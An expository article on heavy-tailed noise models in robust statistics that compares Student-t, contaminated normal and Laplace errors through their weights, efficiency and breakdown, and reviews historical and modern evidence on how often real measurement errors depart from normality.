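# Heavy-tailed noise models in robust statistics: Student-t, Gaussian mixture and Laplace errors compared

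## What a noise model does to an estimate

Robust statistics is the branch of statistics that deals with estimates which stay usable when some of the data are bad, or when the assumptions behind the usual formulas hold only roughly. Much of it starts from a very simple problem. Someone measures one quantity several times, gets slightly different answers and wants a single best value. The standard description is

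y = μ + σ × e

where y is an observation, μ (the location) is the quantity wanted, σ (the scale) is the typical size of an error, and e is a random error with a distribution centred on zero. That distribution is the noise model, or error distribution. The same equation covers regression, with a fitted value that depends on predictors in place of μ.

The usual noise model is the normal, or Gaussian, distribution. It makes large errors so improbable that a few of them can spoil an estimate based on it. Statisticians commonly replace it with one of three distributions. Student's t distribution has a parameter, the degrees of freedom ν, that sets how often large errors occur; ν = 1 gives the Cauchy distribution and infinite ν gives the normal. The contaminated normal mixes two Gaussians with the same centre, a narrow one for ordinary errors and a wide one for occasional large ones. The Laplace,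 or double exponential, distribution has a sharp peak and falls off exponentially on both sides. All three make large errors more probable than the normal does, but they differ a good deal in how much they limit the effect of those errors on the estimate.

Suppose an instrument gives six readings of the same quantity: 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1, 10.2 and 15.0. Their mean is 10.83, which is larger than five of the six, while their median is 10.05. Without the last reading, both would be 10.0. Someone may have miscopied the 15.0, or the instrument may occasionally produce such errors. Six readings are too few to tell which, so any estimate depends on an assumption about the errors, and the noise model states that assumption.

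### From density to loss, score and weight

Write f for the probability density of e, and z = (y − μ)/σ for the standardised residual, the distance of an observation from the centre in units of scale. Maximum likelihood chooses the μ and σ that give the observed data the highest density. After taking logarithms, this amounts to minimising

Σ ρ(zᵢ) + n log σ, where ρ(z) = −log f(z)

over the n observations. The function ρ is a loss: it sets the price of a residual of size z. Anyone who picks an error density has therefore picked a loss, whether or not they think of it that way.

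For a given σ, the minimum over μ lies where the derivative vanishes:

Σ ψ(zᵢ) = 0, where ψ(z) = ρ′(z) = −f′(z)/f(z).

This ψ is the score function. It measures how hard an observation at z pulls on the location estimate, and the estimate sits where the pulls cancel. Dividing the score by the residual gives a weight, w(z) = ψ(z)/z, and the same equation then rearranges to

μ = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

So the estimate is a weighted average whose weights depend on μ. *Iteratively Reweighted Least Squares* (Rubin, 1982) gives the weight for a general density f as −f′(z)/(z f(z)) and applies it to regression.

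For normal errors, log f(z) is −z²/2 plus a constant. The loss is z²/2, the score is ψ(z) = z and every observation has weight 1, so the estimate is the ordinary mean. An observation twice as far from the estimate has twice the influence on it, and this influence has no upper limit. At the mean of 10.83, the residuals of the five lower readings add up to −4.17, and the 15.0 reading offsets them with a residual of +4.17.

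The Laplace density has the loss |z|, apart from a constant, so its score is +1 for every observation above the centre and −1 for every observation below. These cancel when equally many readings lie on each side, which is the definition of the median. The 15.0 now pulls exactly as hard as the 10.1 does. (Any value between 10.0 and 10.1 satisfies the equation for the six readings; taking the midpoint is a convention.)

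An M-estimator is any estimate that minimises a sum of losses of the residuals, whether or not the loss comes from a density. *Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1973), a survey of the field in its early years, describes M-estimators as a slight generalisation of maximum likelihood. The generalisation matters because some useful losses correspond to no density, although every density yields a loss. Hampel's own proposal is an example. Its ψ rises in a straight line, levels off, then slopes down to zero and stays there. Past the point where ψ reaches zero, ρ is flat, so a density proportional to exp(−ρ) would stay constant out to infinity and could not integrate to one. Requiring a proper noise model therefore rules out estimators of this kind.

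### Influence, efficiency and breakdown

Comparing estimators requires some way to measure how they respond to bad data, and what they cost when the data are good.

The influence function describes how an estimate responds to a tiny amount of contamination. Loh (2025), in *Short course on robust statistics*, defines it by replacing a share t of a population with a point mass at x and dividing the resulting change in the estimate by t as t shrinks to zero. The mean becomes (1 − t)μ + tx, a change of t(x − μ), so its influence is x − μ, which has no upper limit. For the median, the influence is +1/(2f(0)) for any x above the centre and −1/(2f(0)) for any x below, where f(0) is the density of the observations at their centre. With normal data and σ = 1, this is ±1.25, however far away x lies.

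Loh also derives the general case, in which the influence function of a location M-estimator is ψ divided by a constant. A graph of ψ therefore shows the effect of an outlier at any distance. If ψ is bounded, a single outlier can shift the estimate by only a limited amount. If ψ also returns towards zero for large residuals (a "redescending" ψ), a sufficiently distant outlier has almost no effect on the estimate.

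Asymptotic relative efficiency is the ratio of two estimators' large-sample variances, with the smaller variance in the numerator so that it never exceeds 1. An estimator's large-sample variance is its average squared influence divided by n, which gives σ²/n for the mean and 1/(4f(0)²n) for the median, where f is the error density. The efficiency therefore depends on the error distribution. Under normal errors f(0) is 0.399/σ, so the median's variance is 1.57σ²/n and its efficiency relative to the mean is 0.64. The median needs about 157 normal observations to match the precision of a mean of 100. Under Laplace errors with mean absolute size b, the mean has variance 2b²/n and the median b²/n, so the mean's efficiency relative to the median is 0.5.

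Loh states the classical result that, under suitable regularity conditions, maximum likelihood has the smallest large-sample variance of any asymptotically unbiased estimator if the errors follow the assumed density. Each noise model therefore gives the best estimator by this criterion when its own density is the correct one. The result does not rank the models when the error density is unknown.

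The breakdown point is the smallest share of bad data that can move an estimate arbitrarily far. One bad reading is enough for the mean. Changing the 15.0 to 150 raises the mean of the six readings to 33.3, while the median stays at 10.05. Moving the median arbitrarily far requires corrupting three of the six, so its breakdown point is one half. Loh uses a slightly different convention, counting the largest share that does no unlimited harm. This gives 0 for the mean and 2/6 for the median of these readings, one observation lower in each case.

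One of Loh's examples connects influence with breakdown by moving a share ε of a standard normal population far to the right. The median then moves to the point b that solves (1 − ε)Φ(b) = 1/2, where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function. At ε = 12.5% the shift is 0.18, while the influence function predicts 0.125 × 1.25, or about 0.16. At 25% the shift is 0.43 and the prediction is 0.31. As ε approaches one half, the median's breakdown point, b goes to infinity. Loh's notes reproduce a rule of thumb from the textbook by Hampel and colleagues that extrapolation from the influence function is quite accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable up to half of it. For the median those limits are 12.5% and 25%, and "usable" is a generous description at 25%, where the prediction is more than a quarter too low. Loh also proves that no estimator that shifts along with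 the data has a smaller worst-case bias than the median.

Breakdown is a crude measure because it registers only unlimited movement. In *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, Ke and Avella Medina (2026) call the classical version very pessimistic because it is based on the worst possible contamination. They ask instead how many observations must change to move an estimate by a stated amount. Applied to the six readings, this measure shows a weakness of the median. Changing one reading can move the median by at most 0.1, but moving the two lowest readings far to the right makes the middle pair 10.2 and 15.0, and the median jumps to 12.6. That error is serious for most purposes, and it takes only two changed readings, whereas breakdown requires changing three.

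Scale needs the same care as location, because every standardised residual depends on it. The standard deviation of the six readings is 2.05, which puts the 15.0 only two standard deviations above the mean. The 15.0 looks unremarkable because it has inflated the standard deviation. Loh raises this problem as an objection to cleaning the data before averaging, since outliers can be hard to recognise without a fairly robust estimate to begin with.

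The median absolute deviation, which Hampel describes as the precise counterpart of the median, is a more robust choice. The six readings lie 0.25, 0.15, 0.05, 0.05, 0.15 and 4.95 from 10.05, and the median of these distances is 0.15. Half of all normal errors lie within 0.6745σ of zero, so multiplying the median distance by 1/0.6745, or 1.483, gives an estimate of σ for normal data, here 0.222. Five of the readings lie within 1.2 times this estimate of 10.05, and the 15.0 lies about 22 times the estimate away.

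### How fast the tails fall

The effect of a reading 22 units out depends on the noise model's tails, meaning how fast its density falls far from the centre. A Gaussian tail falls like exp(−z²/2), so its logarithm drops more and more steeply. The logarithm of an exponential tail drops in a straight line. A power-law tail falls like a power of 1/|z|, so its logarithm drops more and more slowly. Since ψ is the slope of that logarithm with the sign reversed, a reading's pull on the estimate grows with distance under a Gaussian tail, stays constant under an exponential tail and fades under a power-law tail.

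| Noise model | Log density far out | Size of the pull far out | Density at 15.0 relative to the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | −z²/2 | grows as \|z\| | about 10⁻¹⁰⁸ |
| Contaminated normal (ε = 0.1, k = 3) | −z²/(2k²) | grows as \|z\|/k² | about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Laplace | −\|z\| | constant | about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Student-t (ν = 1) | −(ν + 1) log \|z\| | falls as (ν + 1)/\|z\| | about 1/500 |

In the contaminated normal, ε is the probability of a bad error and k is the width of the wide component relative to the narrow one. In the last column, one scale unit is 0.222 in every row. The comparison is not exact because σ has a somewhat different meaning in each family, but no reasonable adjustment would close gaps of this size. Because the normal density at 15.0 is only 10⁻¹⁰⁸, maximum likelihood moves the centre of a normal fit towards that reading and greatly widens its scale.

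Far enough out, the mixture's wide component dominates, so its tail is Gaussian and the pull of an outlier eventually grows again. The mixture therefore limits that pull only over a range that depends on k. If k is 10 instead of 3, the relative density at 15.0 rises from 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ to about 1/1,100. In robust statistics, "heavy-tailed" often just means "heavier than normal", but probability theorists usually reserve the term for densities that fall more slowly than any exponential. By that standard, Student-t is the only heavy-tailed model here.

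### A normal error with a random variance

Student-t, Gaussian mixture and Laplace errors can all be generated by drawing a variance at random and then drawing a normal error with that variance. The resulting distribution is called a scale mixture of normals. Andrews and Mallows (1974) derived necessary and sufficient conditions for a random variable to arise this way, as a ratio Z/V in which Z is standard normal and V is independent of Z.

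Suppose an error is normal given its precision λ, which is one over the variance. If λ follows a gamma distribution with shape and rate both equal to ν/2, the error follows a Student-t distribution with ν degrees of freedom. Arashi (2026) builds a regression model on this representation in *Robust high-dimensional Bayesian regression with non-Gaussian errors under global–local shrinkage priors*. The mean precision is 1 for every ν. When ν is large, the precisions cluster around 1 and the errors are nearly normal, while a small ν makes precisions close to zero common. Andrews and Mallows showed that an exponentially distributed variance produces Laplace errors; for a Laplace scale of b, the mean of that variance is 2b². In the contaminated normal, the variance is 1 with probability 1 − ε and k² with probability ε.

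This can be interpreted as each reading having its own unobserved precision, with a large residual being evidence that the precision was low. For the contaminated normal, this interpretation can be literally true, for example if an instrument has a working state and a faulty one. For the Laplace model, the variance of every measurement would have to be a fresh draw from an exponential distribution. That is harder to believe, so the construction is probably best seen as a mathematical device.

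It is a very useful device, because it explains the weights. If φ is the standard normal density and P the distribution of λ, the error density is

f(z) = ∫ √λ φ(√λ z) dP(λ).

The derivative of φ(u) is −u φ(u), so differentiating under the integral brings down a factor of −λz:

f′(z) = −z ∫ λ √λ φ(√λ z) dP(λ).

Now form the weight −f′(z)/(z f(z)). The factor z cancels, which leaves the integral of λ√λφ(√λ z) divided by the integral of √λφ(√λ z). By Bayes' rule that ratio is the average of λ given a residual of z, so

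w(z) = E(λ | z).

The weight of an observation is its expected precision, given how far from the centre it fell. Polson and Sokolov, in *Fast Compute for ML Optimization* (2026), call a more general version of this the gradient-to-weight identity and credit it to Polson and Scott. Polson and Scott's *Data augmentation for non-Gaussian regression models using variance-mean mixtures* (2011) also allows for lopsided errors by letting the mean of each normal shift with its variance. Polson and Sokolov point out that a fitting algorithm needs only this expected precision, not the whole distribution of λ.

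For Student-t errors, the expected precision is (ν + 1)/(ν + z²). For Laplace errors, it is 1/|z|, which *Quantile Regression Modelling via Location and Scale Mixtures of Normal Distributions* (2019) gives as the mean of an inverse Gaussian distribution. For contaminated normal errors, it lies between 1/k² and 1, and is lower when the error is more likely to have come from the wide component.

An observation's pull on the estimate is its weight times its residual, so a small weight does not guarantee a small pull. At 22 scale units, the Laplace weight is only about 0.045, but the pull is 1, as it is at every distance. The contaminated normal with k = 3 gives a weight of 1/9 and a pull of about 2.5, while the Cauchy distribution gives a weight of 0.004 and a pull of 0.09. An outlier's pull approaches zero with distance only if its weight falls faster than 1/|z|, and of the three replacements,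 only Student-t meets this condition however far out the outlier lies.

### Fitting by repeated weighted least squares

The weights depend on μ and σ, and the best μ and σ depend on the weights, so the natural approach is to alternate between updating the weights and updating μ and σ. The procedure starts from some centre and scale. Each iteration computes the standardised residuals and uses them to calculate the weights, then sets the new μ to the weighted average of the observations and the new σ² to Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − μ)²/n. The iterations continue until the values stop changing. In regression, a weighted least-squares fit replaces the weighted average, and ordinary least-squares software can compute it.

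Rubin explains that this procedure works for a Student-t model because it is an instance of the EM (expectation-maximisation) algorithm, a general method for problems with missing data. The missing data here are the precisions. Each cycle fills them in with their expected values and then fits the model as if those values were known. Every cycle therefore raises the likelihood, and under weak conditions the procedure converges to a local maximum. The same reasoning applies to the other scale mixtures, and λ need not have a named distribution. *A semiparametric scale-mixture regression model and predictive recursion maximum likelihood* (2013) estimates that distribution from the data and still uses the expected precision as the weight in a least-squares fit.

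Rubin illustrates the process with ten draws from a t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom centred on zero. Two of the draws are far from zero, at −5.005 and −4.154. All weights start at 1, so the first estimate is the plain mean, −0.467. The estimate rises to 0.103 in the second cycle and 0.241 in the third, and has settled near 0.315 after twenty. Towards the end, each cycle removes only about a third of the remaining gap, which is slow for numerical optimisation but hardly matters with ten numbers.

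A fit can stop at a local maximum that is not the highest. For the six readings, with σ fixed at 0.222, the Cauchy likelihood has its main peak near 10 and a second, much lower one at about 14.95, where the pull of the high reading balances the weak combined pull of the other five. A fit that started at 15.0 would stop at the lower peak. With σ fixed, the Laplace likelihood has no secondary peaks, though its weight of 1/|z| becomes infinite if the centre lands exactly on a reading. Starting from the median and the rescaled median absolute deviation, here μ = 10.05 and σ = 0.222, puts the search close to the five readings that agree.

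## Why normal errors are doubted: real data and the cost of small departures

Replacing the normal noise model is worthwhile only if real errors depart from it enough to matter. The harm from a given departure can be calculated, but finding out which departures occur requires data.

Two results once made small departures from normality seem to matter little. By the Gauss–Markov theorem, which does not assume normality, the mean has the smallest variance of all linear unbiased estimators, provided the errors are uncorrelated and share one finite variance. Kafadar (2003), in *John Tukey and Robustness*, recounts that Box and Andersen found in 1955 that the usual significance tests give false positives less often than their nominal rate when errors are long-tailed.

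The theorem does not compare the mean with the median, because the median is not linear in the observations. Hampel calls linearity "far too severe a restriction". A test can have a low rate of false alarms and still have a poor chance of detecting a real effect. The statistician John Tukey considered lost precision at least as important as a wrong false-alarm rate, and in 1960 he published a calculation showing how easily precision is lost.

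### Tukey's contaminated samples

Tukey used the contaminated normal with k = 3, so the narrow errors have variance 1 and the wide ones variance 9.

The mean's large-sample variance, multiplied by n, is the variance of a single error:

(1 − ε) × 1 + ε × 9 = 1 + 8ε.

The median's is 1/(4f(0)²), which depends only on the density at the centre. The wide density is a third as high there as the narrow one, so

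f(0) = (1 − ε)φ(0) + εφ(0)/3 = φ(0)(1 − 2ε/3).

Since φ(0) is 0.399, the median's variance times n is 1.571/(1 − 2ε/3)².

Without contamination, the variances of the mean and median are 1 and 1.57. At ε = 0.1 they are 1.800 and 1.803. Making one error in ten wide raises the mean's variance by 80% and the median's by only 15%, and half of the mean's variance (0.9 out of 1.8) now comes from that tenth of the data. By these formulas the two are nearly equal at this point and the mean has the larger variance only above about 10.06% contamination, although Hampel's survey describes the mean as already worse at 10%. According to *Early Sample Measures of Variability* (David, 1998), Laplace had shown by 1818 that the median beats the mean whenever f(0) is greater than 1/(2σ), which is the same comparison rearranged.

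Matching the median is a poor result for the mean, because the median is not very precise here either. Hampel puts the mean's efficiency at about 70% when ε = 0.1. A 6% trimmed mean, which drops the lowest and highest 6% of the observations and averages the rest, stays above about 95% from no contamination to 10%. Trimming therefore protects against this kind of error while losing only a few per cent of efficiency, far less than the median loses.

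Hampel considers these amounts of contamination realistic but the threefold spread too mild. With a tenfold spread (k = 10), the mean's variance becomes 1 + 99ε and the median's becomes 1.571/(1 − 0.9ε)². The median then has the smaller variance once contamination exceeds about 0.6%. At 10% contamination, the variance is 10.9 for the mean and 1.9 for the median.

Gross contamination tends to be visible. Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, considers Tukey's most decisive contribution to be his insight that departures too slight to notice can also do serious damage. In a sample of 100 readings with ε = 0.05 and k = 3, on average five come from the wide component, and only one or two of those lie more than three core standard deviations from the centre. Many analysts would accept such a sample as normal, yet the variance of its mean is 40% higher than with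 clean data.

### Fisher, Eddington and the mean deviation

Estimates of scale deteriorate much sooner. Early in the twentieth century the main candidates were the standard deviation and the mean deviation, which is the average absolute distance from the mean. The astronomer Arthur Eddington observed in 1914 that the mean deviation might do better in practice. Fisher (1920), in *A mathematical Examination of the Methods of determining the Accuracy of Observation*, took the other side: for strictly normal data, the mean deviation is only 88% efficient. David adds that Fisher proved something stronger in the same paper. Once the standard deviation of a normal sample is known, the mean deviation carries no further information about σ. Fisher's opinion of it had not improved by 1939, when he could find nothing to recommend it except quicker arithmetic. (Kafadar names Edgeworth as the mean deviation's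 advocate, but Hampel and Huber both have Eddington.)

For a normal population, the mean deviation has a relative efficiency of 88%. Tukey reopened the question by asking whether this figure would rise or fall if small amounts of a second normal population, with three times the standard deviation, were mixed in.

The answer takes a little algebra. The two estimators converge to different quantities (the mean deviation of normal errors converges to 0.798σ), so a fair comparison divides each one's variance by the square of its own limit. Multiplied by n, the results are

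standard deviation: (κ − 1)/4, where κ = E(e⁴)/E(e²)²

mean deviation: E(e²)/(E|e|)² − 1.

Here κ is the kurtosis, a measure of tail weight that equals 3 for a normal distribution. Normal errors therefore give 0.5 and 0.571, and 0.5/0.571 is Fisher's 88%. For Tukey's mixture,

E(e²) = 1 + 8ε, E(e⁴) = 3(1 + 80ε) and E|e| = 0.798(1 + 2ε).

The standard deviation becomes less precise because its variance depends on the fourth moment of the errors. On average, a wide error contributes 81 times as much to the fourth moment as a narrow one, so 0.18% contamination raises that moment by 14% but the mean absolute error by only 0.4%. The table gives the variances of all four estimators, multiplied by n. For the two scale estimators, the variances are also divided by the square of the value the estimator converges to.

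| Share of wide errors | Mean | Median | Standard deviation | Mean deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.57 | 0.500 | 0.571 |
| 0.18% | 1.01 | 1.57 | 0.584 | 0.582 |
| 1% | 1.08 | 1.59 | 0.907 | 0.631 |
| 5% | 1.40 | 1.68 | 1.663 | 0.817 |
| 10% | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.833 | 0.963 |

The mean deviation's relative efficiency therefore rises quickly with contamination. The two scale estimators are equally efficient at just under 0.18% contamination, and at 5% the standard deviation has twice the variance of the mean deviation. Tukey's paper printed a larger threshold, which David gives as 0.8% and Kafadar as 1.8%; Huber gave the corrected value. Even with the larger threshold, the result surprised most statisticians at the time, according to Gerstenberger and Vogel (2014) in *On the Efficiency of Gini’s Mean Difference*.

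Nobody could detect contamination of 0.18% by looking at the data. On average, a thousand readings contain 1.8 wide errors, of which fewer than one lies beyond three core standard deviations. The normal core alone puts 2.7 readings beyond that limit. Fisher's theorem is correct, but his practical advice based on it requires the errors to be normal to within about two observations in a thousand.

The mean deviation is still not a good robust estimator, because one sufficiently bad reading can make it arbitrarily large. Hampel points out that better choices exist. The median absolute deviation is one, at least when protection against bad readings matters more than precision.

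### How often readings are wrong

Tukey chose his values of ε for illustration. To show that they were realistic, Hampel collected estimates of how often real data sets contain gross errors, such as a misplaced decimal point, a copying mistake or a measurement of the wrong thing.

One engineering source put "wild shots" at about 10% of typical data. Cuthbert Daniel, writing about several kinds of industrial data, considered it usual to find anything from below 1% to 10% or 20%, and mentioned as a rarity a set of about 3,000 points in which he could find nothing wrong. A spot check of medical data in a clinic found 8–12% wrong values. Freedman identified errors one by one in seismogram readings made at different stations, and found that 5% of the readings were certainly wrong and another 2% were suspected to be. Hampel concludes that data usually contain 5–10% wrong values.

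The figures are old and rather informal. The clinic's came from a report at a meeting, and data sets that someone has bothered to check for errors may well be worse than average. The figures also give the number of mistakes but not their size, which matters a great deal, since at ε = 0.1 the mean's variance is 1.8 with k = 3 and 10.9 with k = 10. The counts could also be too low, because a checker finds only the mistakes that look like mistakes. Hampel warns that hidden contamination usually escapes detection.

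Modern data handling may have changed the rates in either direction. Automatic recording removes copying errors, but Hampel worried in 1973 that computers were processing more and more data that no competent statistician had looked at.

### Long series of careful observations

Removing the blunders may not leave normal errors. The usual argument for normality is that a measurement error is the sum of many small independent disturbances, and the central limit theorem makes such sums approximately normal. But the approximation is typically worst, in relative terms, in the far tails, which is where it matters for outliers.

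Astronomy and geodesy provide the best test of normality because they have high-quality samples of several thousand observations each. Hampel reports that even these samples have tails slightly but definitely longer than normal, and that Student reached the same conclusion in 1927 from many small samples. Harold Jeffreys concluded from nine long series that the errors of careful observations made under uniform conditions follow t distributions with about 5 to 9 degrees of freedom.

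Kurtosis is one measure of the size of this departure. For a t distribution with ν above 4, it is 3 + 6/(ν − 4), which gives 9 at ν = 5 and 4.2 at ν = 9. For Tukey's mixture, it is 4.6 at ε = 0.01 and peaks at 8.3 when ε = 0.1. By this measure, the errors of Jeffreys's careful observers, even without blunders, were roughly as far from normal as Tukey's contaminated samples. Hampel puts the mean's efficiency under such errors at 80–93% and the standard deviation's at only 40–83%.

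Jeffreys added two qualifications. Non-uniform conditions, such as a change of observer, lengthen the tails further, and the series closest to normal often had markedly correlated errors. Correlated errors can make the mean far less reliable than σ²/n implies, even when the histogram looks Gaussian, so a normal-looking series is not necessarily a better one.

### Disagreements between laboratories

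Jeffreys's series mostly show how much repeated measurements from one set-up vary. Bailey (2017), in *Not Normal*, measured how much results from separate studies of the same quantity differ, using about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. The data came from medical trials, nuclear physics, particle physics and comparisons between laboratories in fields such as analytical chemistry and toxicology. Every quantity had at least five measurements with stated uncertainties.

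The true values are mostly unknown, so Bailey compared the measurements in pairs. For two results xᵢ and xⱼ with reported uncertainties uᵢ and uⱼ,

z = |xᵢ − xⱼ| / √(uᵢ² + uⱼ²).

For example, results of 10.0 ± 0.3 and 10.9 ± 0.4 differ by 0.9 with a combined uncertainty of 0.5, so z = 1.8. If errors were normal and everyone judged their uncertainties correctly, z would follow the distribution of the absolute value of a standard normal variable. Because a quantity measured many times yields a huge number of pairs, Bailey weighted the pairs so that each quantity counted in proportion to its number of measurements. He then fitted a t distribution to each field's histogram, with both ν and the width free.

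| Data or distribution | Fitted ν | Share beyond 5 | Share beyond 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory comparisons | 1.64 ± 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.042 |
| Nuclear physics | 1.99 ± 0.06 | 0.033 | 0.009 |
| Particle physics | 2.75 ± 0.10 | 0.024 | 0.004 |
| Medical trials | 3.30 ± 0.11 | 0.020 | 0.003 |
| Fundamental constants | 1.81 ± 0.15 | 0.078 | 0.029 |
| Normal | | 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻²³ |
| Student-t, ν = 10 | | 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
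| Exponential | | 0.007 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Student-t, ν = 2 | | 0.038 | 0.010 |
| Cauchy | | 0.13 | 0.063 |

Disagreements beyond five combined uncertainties are about 35,000 times as common in medical trials as they would be under a normal distribution, and about 200,000 times as common in the laboratory comparisons. Measurements of the fundamental constants, a small extra set of seven quantities that includes the speed of light and Newton's gravitational constant, did worse than most ordinary physics measurements. Old results do not explain the heavy tails. 93% of the data from laboratory comparisons were less than 16 years old, and dropping everything from before 2000 left most of the tails as heavy as before.

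The exponential row, a Laplace distribution with b = 1, also fails to match the data, but a larger b would raise its tail, so a fairer comparison is one that holds for any b. Under an exponential tail, the share beyond a distance t is exp(−t/b), so the share beyond 10 must equal the square of the share beyond 5. For medical trials the square of 0.020 is 0.0004, but the observed share beyond 10 is 0.003, over seven times as large. The excess is about eightfold in nuclear physics, sevenfold in particle physics and threefold in the laboratory comparisons. The mismatch is worse if each separate measurement has a Laplace error. With b chosen to match the observed share beyond 5, the difference between two such errors exceeds 10 only about half to two thirds as often as the squared share implies.

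Several earlier studies of nuclear and particle data reported exponential tails. Bailey notes that all of them had excluded some measurements; the largest discarded the 20% of the data that disagreed most for each quantity. Even after these exclusions, their tails were heavier than exponential beyond about five units. Pooling many quantities with exponential tails of different widths could look like a power law, but Bailey thinks this would require wild variation in how well people judge their uncertainties.

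Bailey tried many functions, and t distributions fitted best by far. A mixture of two Gaussians is harder to rule out from the published shares alone. A mixture with a core of width 1.35 and a 6.3% component of width 5 comes within 0.015 of the medical shares at distances of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10. The t distribution and the mixture differ clearly only at larger distances, where there are few observations.

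#### What the differences include

A pair is bad if either member is bad, so the shares in the table overstate the frequency of bad measurements. If a proportion p of measurements disagree with nearly everything else, they spoil a proportion 1 − (1 − p)² of the pairs, or about 2p. The 12% for laboratory comparisons corresponds to roughly 6% of measurements, which falls within Hampel's range for gross errors, and the 2% for medical trials to about 1%. Allowing for pairing does not make the tails any lighter. Bailey used simulation to infer the distribution of individual measurements and obtained slightly lower values of ν than for the pairs, from about 1.5 for laboratory comparisons to 2.8 for medical trials.

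Some of the large disagreements come from plain mistakes. One laboratory reported the radioactivity of a water sample as 139,352 ± 0.82 becquerels per kilogram when the true value was about 31. Others come from systematic errors, which affect every reading taken with the same apparatus or method. In 1996 a German team published a value for the gravitational constant that was 50 standard uncertainties from the accepted one, and it took eight years to trace the discrepancy to a plausible but false assumption about part of the apparatus.

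A systematic error of this kind cannot be seen in one laboratory's readings, because it shifts them all together and leaves their spread unchanged. It appears as an outlier only when someone compares the result with those from other laboratories. That probably explains much of the gap between Bailey's ν of about 2 to 3 and Jeffreys's 5 to 9. Bailey makes the same distinction, arguing that repeated measurements with one instrument share most of their systematic effects and ought to be closer to normal. Earlier work found ν between about 3 and 9 for such measurements.

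Misjudged uncertainties also contribute, because z is calculated by dividing by the reported uncertainty. If everyone understated their uncertainty by the same factor, the distribution of z would only be wider. But if some understate it badly and others do not, z follows a scale mixture, in which a result with an overoptimistic error bar behaves like a draw from a wide component. Bailey's z values therefore describe errors relative to claimed precision. Their distribution applies to someone who combines published results, but not to someone who averages repeated readings from one instrument and estimates σ from their spread.

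Bailey proposes a reason why the mixture should be close to a t distribution. Suppose that researchers run N independent consistency checks and publish only when the results agree about as well as expected. The checks usually catch large hidden errors, but small ones survive, and occasionally a large one survives by luck. If the sizes of possible systematic errors follow a power law with exponent α before any checking, the remaining errors follow a distribution very close to a t with ν = N − 1 + α. With α = 1, a ν of 2 or 3 would mean two or three effective checks, which is believable given how hard it is to change every piece of equipment, every method and every person between measurements. However, the argument depends heavily on the power law, which Bailey supports mainly by analogy with software faults, power cuts and other failures of complex systems.

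Heavy tails are not inevitable. Measurements of physical standards by six leading national laboratories gave ν = 9.9 ± 2.6. Chemical analyses by the same six gave ν = 2.1 ± 0.3, so general competence cannot explain the lighter tails for physical standards. Bailey credits shared methods and regular comparisons, and adds that consistency is easier to achieve than accuracy. Laboratories that use the same method can all make the same error. This is the problem of correlated errors that Jeffreys warned about, but on a larger scale. In physics, measurements published close together in time also agree better than those published far apart, which suggests that expectations or common methods make results more alike. Without those influences, the tails would probably be even heavier.

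Huber recalls that when he and Tukey were planning a large simulation study at Princeton in 1970–71, he wanted to include the t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, but Tukey objected that it was too close to normal. A few months later, a senior statistician told Huber that the same distribution was too long-tailed to be of practical interest. Huber thought the truth lay between these views. Jeffreys's evidence suggests that its tails are too heavy for careful work with one instrument, while Bailey's suggests that they are about right, or even too light, for results from different laboratories.

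### Historical measurements with known answers

Heavy tails do not guarantee that a robust estimator will be more accurate than the mean. In *Do Robust Estimators Work with Real Data?*, Stigler (1977) applied eleven estimators to twenty data sets from measurements of the sun's parallax in 1761, the density of the earth in 1798 and the speed of light around 1880. He then compared the results with modern values, which are far more accurate. Light trimming improved somewhat on the mean, but the mean compared favourably with many of the newer estimators.

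This is the best evidence against heavy protection, since nobody chose the errors to suit a theory. But there are only twenty sets, and they did not come from twenty independent experiments. *Michelson, the Master of Light, and his data* explains that Stigler split Albert Michelson's 1879 speed-of-light readings into five sets of 20 for convenience. Michelson had taken the readings over a run of days under varying conditions, with as many as ten on some days.

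Systematic error also counts when estimates are compared with modern values. An estimator's average squared distance from the truth is its squared bias plus its variance. If a faulty calibration shifts all 20 readings in a set by half a standard deviation, the squared bias is 0.25σ², while the variance of the mean is σ²/20, or 0.05σ². A robust estimator with a fifth less variance than the mean reduces the total from 0.30σ² to 0.29σ², an improvement of about 3% that could easily go undetected in twenty data sets. Stigler's paper considers bias as well as non-normality, and for data like these the shared bias may matter more than the choice among the eleven estimators.

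## The case for Student-t errors

Student-t distributions fitted the errors of both Jeffreys's observers and Bailey's laboratories well, with ν ranging from below 2 to about 9. The t family covers that whole range and approaches the normal distribution as ν increases, so an analyst who assumes t errors need not decide in advance whether the data are clean. Estimating ν also helps check whether normal errors would have been adequate, as the worked example *Resistant* points out.

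A Student-t model doesn't require anyone to label the outliers. Astronomers often use sigma-clipping, which discards every reading beyond a chosen multiple of the standard deviation. Martin and Mortlock (2025), in *An approach to robust Bayesian regression in astronomy*, object that such rules depend on arbitrary thresholds. With a cut-off at three units, a reading 2.9 units out gets full weight, while one 3.1 units out is discarded. A t model with ν = 4 gives them weights of 0.40 and 0.37.

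The idea became a general method in 1989, when Lange, Little and Taylor set out maximum likelihood for t errors in models with one or more responses. They advised estimating ν from large samples and fixing it in small ones, according to *Robust Regression with Student's T* (Ng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Four is a common fixed value. *Stacks*, an example for the OpenBUGS software, uses it for a regression on 21 days of data from a chemical plant, because so few observations provide little information about the tails. Stan's *Robust noise models* shows that switching from normal to t errors in the Stan modelling language takes a one-line change, with ν supplied as a constant.

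### The density and the pull of a reading

With z = (y − μ)/σ as before, the Student-t density of an observation is

f(y) = (C/σ) × (1 + z²/ν)^(−(ν+1)/2), where C = Γ((ν+1)/2) / (√(πν) Γ(ν/2)).

Here Γ is the gamma function, and C only makes the total probability equal to one. Apart from a constant, the loss is

ρ(z) = ((ν + 1)/2) × log(1 + z²/ν).

For small z this is close to (ν + 1)z²/(2ν), a parabola like the normal loss. For large z it grows only like (ν + 1) log |z|. Differentiating gives the score, and dividing the score by z gives the weight:

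ψ(z) = (ν + 1)z/(ν + z²) and w(z) = (ν + 1)/(ν + z²).

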